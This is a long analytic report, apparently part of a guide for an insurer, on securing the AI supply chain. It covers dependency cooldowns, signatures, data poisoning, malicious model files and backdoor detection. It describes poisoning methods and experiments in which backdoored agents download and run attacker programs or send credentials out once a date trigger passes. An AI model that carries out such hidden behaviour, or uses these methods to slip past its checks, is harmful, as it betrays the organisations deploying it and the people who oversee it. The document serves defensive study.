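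All this favours checking before use, but the organisation has to check the same code it will run. Researchers at SafeDep demonstrated a way around such checks in January 2026, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes it. An author publishes a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an AI agent, and one of its scripts requests an outside package without specifying an exact version. At the time of the review, that package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next run of the script downloads it.

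No reviewer could have found the malicious code, because nobody had published it yet. Pinning the version would have blocked this route of attack with almost no effort.

### The quarantine period

Most tools call the quarantine period a cooldown. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, trace the feature to 2019, when Renovate, a program that proposes software updates, added a waiting period. Its purpose then was stability, because the JavaScript registry npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break any project that had already adopted it. In November 2025, William Woodruff argued for waiting as a defence against attacks. He examined ten supply chain attacks, and eight had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of the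 available tools.

A larger set of cases supports the same conclusion. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because every known removal happened within 2.5 days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

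These figures probably overstate the benefit of a quarantine period, because both collections consist of attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, too long for any practical quarantine to have stopped it. It was downloaded 37,100 times. The figures also cover only software packages. Researchers can read a package's code within hours, but a backdoor in a model's weights might go unnoticed for much longer, so the insurer's seven-day quarantine for a new model is a guess.

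Few projects chose to delay updates when they had to turn the delay on themselves. Dependabot, GitHub's own update program, introduced the option in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with a working Dependabot configuration had used it by the end of April 2026, usually with a seven-day delay. None of the 135 had dropped it altogether. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default. A delay in the update program alone doesn't stop a developer from installing a ten-minute-old version by hand, but the main installers for JavaScript and Python now support delays too.

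The way a tool applies the waiting period can undermine it. The installer pnpm waits one day by default, but it accepts a younger version if no older one fits the request. Santos-Grueiro therefore advises users to set the period explicitly, which makes it strict. For one type of component, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. An attacker with a stolen PyPI token could once add a malicious file to an old release that had already passed users' waiting periods. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. Larson, who announced the rule on the registry's blog, knew of no attack that had used this method.

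*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install a new version works only because other people install it first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited a week, it says, attacks would be discovered a week later. The objection has some force, but security companies also scan new releases soon after publication and can find attacks before anyone is harmed. Nobody knows how many attacks would be discovered if no one installed early. A delay at the registry would be fairer, because it would apply to everyone while scanners checked the release. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, already offers a 48-hour delay.

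### Fixes that cannot wait

Waiting to install new versions protects only against malicious ones. An age check doesn't catch an unintended flaw in a version the insurer already runs, and it delays the new version that fixes the flaw.

LiteLLM had both problems within five weeks. After the malicious release in March, researchers found a flaw in how the gateway checked its users' keys. The gateway copied the text of the key directly into a database query, so anyone who could reach it could add their own commands and read the database, which held its credentials for model providers, without logging in. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after GitHub's global database listed it. The attacker went directly to the three tables that held the most valuable secrets.

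The 36 hours are counted from the global listing. LiteLLM had published its own advisory almost four days earlier, on 20 April, so the first observed attempt came more than five days after the flaw became public. Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a working key. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look urgent, though its timeline gives the dates of both the advisory and the listing.

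If the repaired version was released at the same time as LiteLLM's advisory, a three-day quarantine would have ended on 23 April, before the attack on 26 April, but a seven-day quarantine would not have ended until 27 April. The customers in danger in April were the slowest to update, unlike in March, when the fastest were at risk.

The insurer's emergency route for such fixes might work like this:

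1. An analyst confirms the flaw from a source that the package's publisher doesn't control. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen account could get a malicious release through by describing it as an urgent fix.
2. Engineers reduce the exposure at once. For the LiteLLM flaw, Clark recommends filtering out suspicious requests or restricting the gateway to an internal network, and either could be in place before the update.
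3. A named approver exempts one exact version from the wait.
4. The gate still verifies the hash and signature, scans the package and runs it on an isolated machine without real credentials. An engineer reads the differences from the previous version.
5. After the update, staff revoke any credentials that the flaw could have exposed.

The third step matters because a broad exemption lasts longer than the emergency. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, 290 public projects had exempted whole packages from a related safety rule. A project that exempted all of axios, a popular JavaScript package, to install the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's version 0.30.4.

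Some tools can do part of this automatically. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a published flaw. These tools are faster than an approver, but they can't act until the flaw is in the database they read. In the LiteLLM case, a tool that relied on GitHub's global database would have detected the flaw nearly four days late.

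### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A gate that checks models before use also needs a reference for the correct file, and the simplest is a hash. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a small tool that stores a model's hash next to the model and checks the model against it before loading. The check took 0.03 seconds for a 10-megabyte file and 3.3 seconds for a gigabyte. At the same speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes, which is short enough for the insurer to run the check at every load.

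An attacker who can replace the model can often replace the hash stored beside it so that the two match. The tool can prevent this by adding a code computed with a secret key. But everyone who can verify such a code can also create one, so it doesn't show which of them created it. In Dhekne's tests the tool also accepted replayed evidence, so an attacker could restore an old, flawed model along with its once-valid code.

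Only the publisher can create a public signature, and anyone can verify it. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported in a Google white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, that developers seldom used the signing feature on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They thought this was probably because looking after a long-lived key takes work.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes that work by using keys that last only minutes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a specification in 2025 for signing whole models with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. With Sigstore, the steps are these:

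1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher proves its identity to Sigstore, either by logging in or with the workload identity of its build job. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key for about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest with the key and then discards the key.
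4. A public log records the signature and the time. Anyone can later confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.
5. The customer's software recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and the log entry, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects.

Customers can easily leave out the last comparison or make it too strict. Without it, the gate would accept a model that an attacker had signed under their own name. When a build job signs a release, the certificate names the code repository, the build file and the branch or release tag. Santos-Grueiro found that an alert on any change to this identity would have triggered for 75.8% of the packages that had at least two releases signed this way, mostly because each release had a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags lowered the figure to 13.9%. The insurer could therefore require the expected repository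 and build file but accept any release tag.

Malware can also carry a genuine identity. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' approved build processes. A missing signature doesn't prove an attack, either. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, one of the most-downloaded npm packages, published a security fix by hand, without the signed build record that other releases had. An optional pnpm rule that refuses releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones still blocks that fix.

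A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording that. The build service writes and signs a statement, called provenance, that gives the file's hash, the source code used and the build steps. At level 3 of SLSA's build requirements, the service must also keep the signing key away from the build job, so that malware inside the job can't forge the statement.

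| Evidence | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made the file, or whether it was safe at the start |
| Code made with a shared key | Somebody who holds the key vouched for the file | Which holder did so, or that this is the current version |
| Signature with a verified identity | The holder of that identity signed these exact files | That the holder is honest, or that nobody stole the identity |
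| SLSA provenance | The build service recorded these inputs and steps for this file | That the service was free of intruders, or that the inputs were harmless |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded software that matches the expected measurements | That the software and model are harmless, or that nobody tampered physically with the machine |

The provenance row is the weakest for model weights. Training isn't exactly repeatable, so nobody can confirm the stated data and procedure by comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that provenance only shifts the customer's trust to whoever signed the statement. They suggest checking whether a repeated training run gives statistically similar weights, or training on hardware that can attest to its own state. Neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. The statistical check could also miss a backdoor that changes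 the weights less than they normally vary between runs.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that works with incomplete evidence. The publisher signs claims about the training, such as the dataset versions and code, and about the release, such as the file format and scan results. Each claim includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach it to another file. The gate verifies the claims, then allows the model, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. For example, if a model arrives unsigned and in a format that can run code, the gate holds it and lists what the publisher would have to supply.

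The paper presents a design and reports no full results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a malicious package, malicious model files and backdoored models. They intend to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which will matter just as much because a gate that flagged everything would have perfect coverage. They accept that static checks can't fully detect backdoors.

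### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A question-and-answer test can easily miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a random code of 12 letters and digits, there are about 4.7 billion billion possibilities. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 75,000 years on average to find the right one. Someone who can examine the model's weights may do much better, and researchers have built tools for this, with mixed results.

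Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would defeat even those tools. In their setting, a customer pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

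Their first theorem covers any classifier. The firm adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the original model's answer is used. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, but the firm can hide one in small details of an input, such as the last digits of its numbers.

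According to the theorem, a tester who lacks the key has only a negligible probability of finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ, even if the tester can query both. The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that the tester can only query the models. The last assumption matters because someone who read the altered model's weights might notice the extra component.

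The second theorem drops this last assumption but covers only certain simple models. In one kind, a large set of random numbers transforms the input, and training adjusts only the final layer. The firm trains the model correctly on the right data and cheats only by drawing the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. A tester who sees all the weights and training data still can't distinguish the result from a model whose random numbers have no such pattern.

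The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve in practice. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, because a fast solution would also let quantum computers solve older problems that researchers have studied for decades without finding a fast method. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple neural network, under a different assumption.

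The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has used one or that cruder backdoors are equally hard to find. A large language model is also far more complex than the models in the second theorem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to larger networks and language models, but with stronger assumptions. Its construction for neural networks requires the seller to scramble the network before delivery to hide how it works, so a customer who refused scrambled models would avoid that construction.

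For a backdoor of this kind, d in the audit formula is practically zero for every feasible test. Testing daily instead of yearly therefore makes no difference, and neither does hiring a better auditor. Repeated hash checks are still worthwhile because they reveal whether someone has replaced the approved file.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that this works for some tasks. Their method sends the model random-looking inputs in place of the suspicious one and calculates the answer from the results.

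As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, and the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. To get the answer for x, which might contain a trigger, the customer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Because r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any input, so the trigger in x is gone.

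If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, each of the two answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is correct at least 98% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The customer doesn't need to read the weights, and the procedure works however well the backdoor is hidden.

The defence depends on the task having a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain other functions with a simple description. No such formula determines whether an insurer should pay a claim, given a letter and three photographs, so the insurer cannot use the method to clean its claims assistant. The method does show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it cannot be detected.

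Controlling a model's origin is more practical. In the second theorem, the dishonest firm needs to choose the random numbers. A customer can prevent this by supplying the numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. A model's starting weights can be reproduced from a short number called a seed, so two parties could agree on the seed, compute the starting weights separately and compare hashes. The training that follows would still need trustworthy staff and machines.

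The insurer could do all of this for a small fraud-detection model by training it on its own isolated machines from a verified snapshot of its data. An attacker would then have to poison the data or get into the training machines. For a large open-weight model, the insurer can't afford to repeat the training and has to rely on the developer's honesty and security. A signature lets it confirm that the file came from that developer. It can also limit the damage a hidden trigger could do, for instance by requiring an employee to approve every payment above €1,000.

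## Experiments with poisoned data, tampered models and the tools that look for them

Mathematical proofs show that some backdoors escape every practical test, but they don't show how hard cruder backdoors are to plant or how many of them today's tools would find. Researchers study both questions by poisoning a dataset or tampering with a model file, then comparing the result with a clean version. Because they know exactly what they altered, they can be confident about what caused any difference. But they also chose the attack, so their success rates don't measure how often anyone attempts it outside the laboratory.

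### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

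The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers halved or doubled the clean text for the two smaller sizes, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

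They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden actions in AI agents through fine-tuning, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples.

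This matters to the insurer because it fine-tunes models on its own claims. Adding more clean claims would not weaken the effect of a few hundred poisoned ones. A manifest that records what share of the data came from each source would barely show them, since 250 examples in a million is 0.025%. Signed entries that show who added each example would be more useful.

Anthropic's account of the study says it is unclear whether the figure of 250 holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

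### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive post-training. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and developers usually select its data much more carefully than pretraining data. In the study's experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

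A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a successful attack made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

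The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each test request. When the trigger was one that could occur naturally in a user's folder names, the largest model carried out the attack at least once for 92.7% of requests, the middle model for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. A rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, worked for only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model. The success rate for a single try may be much lower, since an average of about 8% per try would be enough to reach 92.7% in 32 tries.

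Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents attempted the attack in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

A harmful backdoor survived clean post-training in the experiment, which answers part of the question that the 2025 study left open. However, the main runs poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still carried out some attacks when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, about the same amount of text as in the 250 documents. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and a commercial developer's post-training may be more thorough than the open-source recipe that Hu and colleagues adapted.

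### How poison gets into a dataset

An attacker first has to get the poisoned material into the training data. Anthropic considers this the harder part, and notes that someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

An attacker can poison some image datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still link to, as the NSA warns. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues checked ten such datasets in 2022 for *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. The researchers found no sign that anyone was exploiting this.

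The work shows why a one-time check of such a dataset can fail. An auditor could inspect every image in March and approve the list. A team that downloaded the images in June might then receive different ones that the auditor had never seen, even though the list and its hash had not changed.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, and the most popular download tool can perform them. The checks also reject harmless images that a website has merely resized, because resizing changes the hash. Distributing addresses instead of images remains common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that is distributed this way. LAION-5B's developers withdrew its list when the abuse material came to light, and issued a new version without those links in August 2024. A company that downloaded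 the dataset in 2022 would still have the old list unless it replaced its copy.

Attackers may also be able to poison text datasets by planting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets are built. When they inserted their own text into saved copies of these pages, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that planted comments would reach training data through about 0.13% of all pages. Advertisements didn't work, because their content never reached the extracted text.

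At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. But they worked on saved pages to avoid harming real websites, so no moderator or spam filter could delete the comments. The true yield could be much lower.

They also trained models on poisoned text that favoured one brand over another, and here model size had the opposite effect from the one in the agent experiment. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This experiment planted a general preference, whereas the agent experiment planted a rule tied to a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite a preference more easily than such a rule, because the data contains no examples of the trigger.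 The insurer shouldn't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean claims will remove whatever was planted in it.

Outside the laboratory, people are already trying to poison training data, and some of their material reaches web archives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for the output of tools that people use to feed poisoned text to AI companies' web crawlers, and found that Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these tools between January and June 2026. This count isn't comparable with the 250 documents in the experiment, because those all taught the same trigger and developers' filters may remove the 564 before training. A list of known bad hashes wouldn't catch the tools' output, because they write new text for each request.

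### Poisoned documents in a live system

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports on PoisonedRAG, an experiment in poisoning the document collections that live systems search. Adding five malicious documents for each targeted question made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

So few poisoned documents can work because the system searches the whole collection but passes only a few passages to the model. If the insurer's assistant searched 200,000 documents, five poisoned ones would make up 0.0025% of the collection, but they could still supply most of the passages the model received when a customer asked the targeted question. As with training data, limiting the percentage of untrusted material would give little protection.

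The 90% applies only to questions the attacker picked in advance, not to all of the assistant's answers. An attacker who wanted to affect 100 unrelated questions would need about 500 documents, at five per question. The attacker also needs a way to add documents. At the insurer, submitting a repair estimate could be enough if the assistant indexes estimates automatically.

### Files that run code when they load

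Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file and a backdoor in the weights need separate checks. Pickle files can carry malware because loading one can call almost any Python function, including ones that run system commands. A restricted loader allows only functions on an approved list, which blocks the attack but may also block harmless models that need other functions. A scanner examines the file before it is loaded and warns the user.

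PickleBall is a restricted loader that creates a separate list of approved functions for each software library, using the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model would need. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the harmless models correctly (79.8%) and blocked all the malicious ones. The loader built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones.

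*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that imitates the loading process without running any dangerous step. The scanner extracts the suspicious operations and uses a language model to classify them as normal loading or an attack. The researchers tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, including most of the malicious files from the PickleBall test.

| Tool | Type | Tested by | Harmless files refused or flagged | Malicious files missed |
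|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Loader | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
| DITTO | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
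| Fickling | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |

Some older scanners failed because they relied on incomplete lists of dangerous functions. Others read files differently from the software that would later load them, so they could miss code that would run. Some scans also didn't finish. ModelScan gave no result for about 21% of the files in the DITTO test, and the table leaves these out. An admission gate should refuse a file if the scan doesn't finish.

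False alarms matter because malicious files are probably rare. If the insurer scanned 1,000 pickle files and one was malicious, then at their false-alarm rates DITTO would wrongly flag about seven files and PickleScan 287. Staff who had cleared the first 200 by hand might not look closely at the next. The insurer could avoid most of this work by accepting only formats that can't run code and using the scanner for exceptions.

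PickleBall's refusals were concentrated in a few libraries. It loaded all 76 models from a popular library for comparing sentences, but only 15 of 51 from one version of YOLO, an image-recognition system. An organisation that uses only text models might therefore see far fewer refusals than average. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added less than 2% to loading time. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though nobody has observed this.

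DITTO's result depends heavily on the language model it uses as a judge. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. Anyone who changes the judging model should test the scanner again. An attacker could also put text in the file to make the model classify the code as harmless. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary trial, but that isn't enough evidence to rely on.

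The labels in these tests can be wrong. Qin and colleagues inspected one of the 84 models labeled malicious in the PickleBall test, ran it in isolation and found it harmless, though PickleBall had been credited with blocking it. One file hardly changes the scores, but the perfect results on both tests come from researchers who built the tool and also assembled the test files. Those results show that the tools stop known kinds of attack, but an attacker who studies the tools can look for others.

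### Looking for backdoors in the weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that a Microsoft team built to find backdoors in language models whose weights are available. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. Some of this text is memorised training data. The scanner picks out recurring phrases and checks each for signs that it is a trigger, such as the model's output becoming unusually predictable. It then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

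The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

The same team tested two detectors from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than their inventors had reported. On 12 backdoored versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rates were 77% for BAIT, 42% for ICLScan and 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan also had to be given a description of the bad behaviour in advance. The new scanner might also do worse when other people test it on their own backdoors.

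The main assumption behind Bullwinkel and colleagues' method is that the trigger is a more or less fixed phrase that the model learned in fine-tuning. The method can search for candidates without the phrase or the behaviour being known in advance, but the final step needs some way to recognise bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. They also found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier, but they acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

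*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic. The model behaved differently when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it, so counting recurring phrases would not work in this case.

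*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests another detector, which measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and looks for changes larger than those in fine-tuned models known to be clean. It caught every backdoor in the tests but also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used a lower learning rate. When corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor. The insurer would need clean models for comparison, and it seldom knows exactly how a model it downloaded was trained.

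Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour and tried to work out which situation triggered it. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors, but even with that knowledge they failed in more realistic settings.

Detection is much easier when the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with known triggers, and found that patterns in their internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which simple detectors read a model's internal activity without prior examples of the trigger. They ranked triggered examples above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

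The insurer could run such detectors on its own copies of a model while they process claims. It couldn't use them to check a model for backdoors before deployment, because nothing unusual happens until somebody uses the trigger. The 99% figure also comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and an attacker might train a model to hide the signal.

### When to re-test a model that hasn't changed

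If a model's hash still matches the approved one, repeating last month's tests will mostly give the same results. Suppose the insurer has eight open-weight models and a full set of tests takes an engineer one day per model. Re-testing every month would take 96 working days a year and find almost nothing new. Re-testing only after an important advance in detection, with two such advances in a year, would take 16 days and might find a backdoor that the old tests couldn't.

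A published trigger is the clearest reason to test again. The insurer can try the phrase on every model in a few minutes. A new detection method is worth applying if it detects a kind of trigger the old one missed. The first reliable test for topic-based triggers would justify scanning every model, but an improved scanner for fixed phrases would add little for a model that had already passed a good one.

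Stored model files should also be re-scanned, which takes little time. DITTO took an average of 4.2 seconds per file, so 1,000 files would take about 70 minutes. A malicious file that ModelScan passed in 2025 might fail a DITTO scan, even though neither the file nor its hash had changed.

A model's behavior can change because its surroundings change, even if its weights do not. In *SilentCall*, a poisoned agent behaved normally until the date in its instructions was in 2026, when it also began sending credentials to an attacker. An audit in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but the same file would have been dangerous a month later. The insurer can test for this at admission by running its baseline tests with dates several years ahead and varying other settings it expects to change, such as the name of the system or the user's country.

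The value of a re-test also depends on how easily staff can confirm an alarm. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a new scanner finds 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models, about 50 of every 51 alarms would be false. If the scanner reports only a suspicious score, the insurer faces a long investigation or has to withdraw a model that is probably clean. If it reports a candidate trigger, as the Microsoft scanner does, an engineer can type in the phrase and see how the model responds.

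The insurer can't run most of these scanners on a hosted model, because the scanners need the model's weights. It can try published triggers through the provider's interface, but only the provider can apply a new method that reads the weights or internal activity. The contract could therefore require the provider to say which methods it has used on the current version and when it last ran them.

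## Measurements of public models, software packages and hosted services

To learn how many models in public use are unsafe, or how often a hosted model changes without notice, researchers have to count what other people have published, because laboratory experiments can't measure either. Most of their counts come from Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, because anyone can search both. Few outsiders can see companies' private model stores, and an admission gate may already have blocked the worst files there, so percentages from public sites don't apply to them.

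### How many packages an AI system depends on

To measure the software behind an AI system, Cesarano and Monperrus first listed the jobs it has to do, from scheduling training runs to searching documents. They had a language model suggest open-source projects for each job and kept only those that a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, confirmed were used in production. This left 48 projects, each pinned to one release.

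The 48 projects name 4,664 packages in their own dependency lists. Those packages depend on others, and tracing every dependency gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages they pull in contain another 309 million, so an organisation that chooses these projects also gets nearly four times as much code that it didn't choose.

The count is incomplete because Cesarano and Monperrus included only the direct dependencies of projects written in C and C++, and couldn't capture links that no package list records, such as a program's reliance on a graphics driver. However, few organisations would run all 48 projects. The insurer would need many of them to train and host its own models, but far fewer if it only sent requests to a commercial API.

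Most organisations cannot manually review their whole stack every year. At one hour per package, one person would need almost seven working years to review 11,508 packages, and an hour is very little time because the packages average about 27,000 lines each. If an auditor instead picked 100 packages at random, the chance of including one particular bad package would be less than 1%.

These figures are good evidence for automating checks, but not yet for running them continuously. A tool could compare all 11,508 packages with a list of known flaws in one night, and do so only once a year. Whether it should run more often depends on how quickly packages change and how quickly people find flaws in them, and a count of fixed versions doesn't measure either rate.

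### Flagged models and where they end up

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected data on every public model repository on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They found about 2.67 million of these repositories, which are folders that hold a model's files and documentation. About 734,000 had appeared since 1 September 2025, or about 4,000 a day.

Most models on the hub attract little attention. Wu and colleagues excluded the newest repositories and those probably too small to contain a model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 (about 7%) had at least two likes. Percentages calculated across all models on the hub therefore mostly reflect models that few people have noticed.

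Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI listed as unsafe in January 2026. The list covers three kinds of threat: code that runs when somebody loads the model, hidden changes to a model's structure that produce manipulated answers, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The researchers then searched for the models' names elsewhere.

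| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models that others derived from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Public web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

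One of the flagged models classifies text as positive or negative, and users have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications. Other developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format. The other 20 could have inherited the unsafe file format, but a customer who checked them against a list of flagged model names might find no match.

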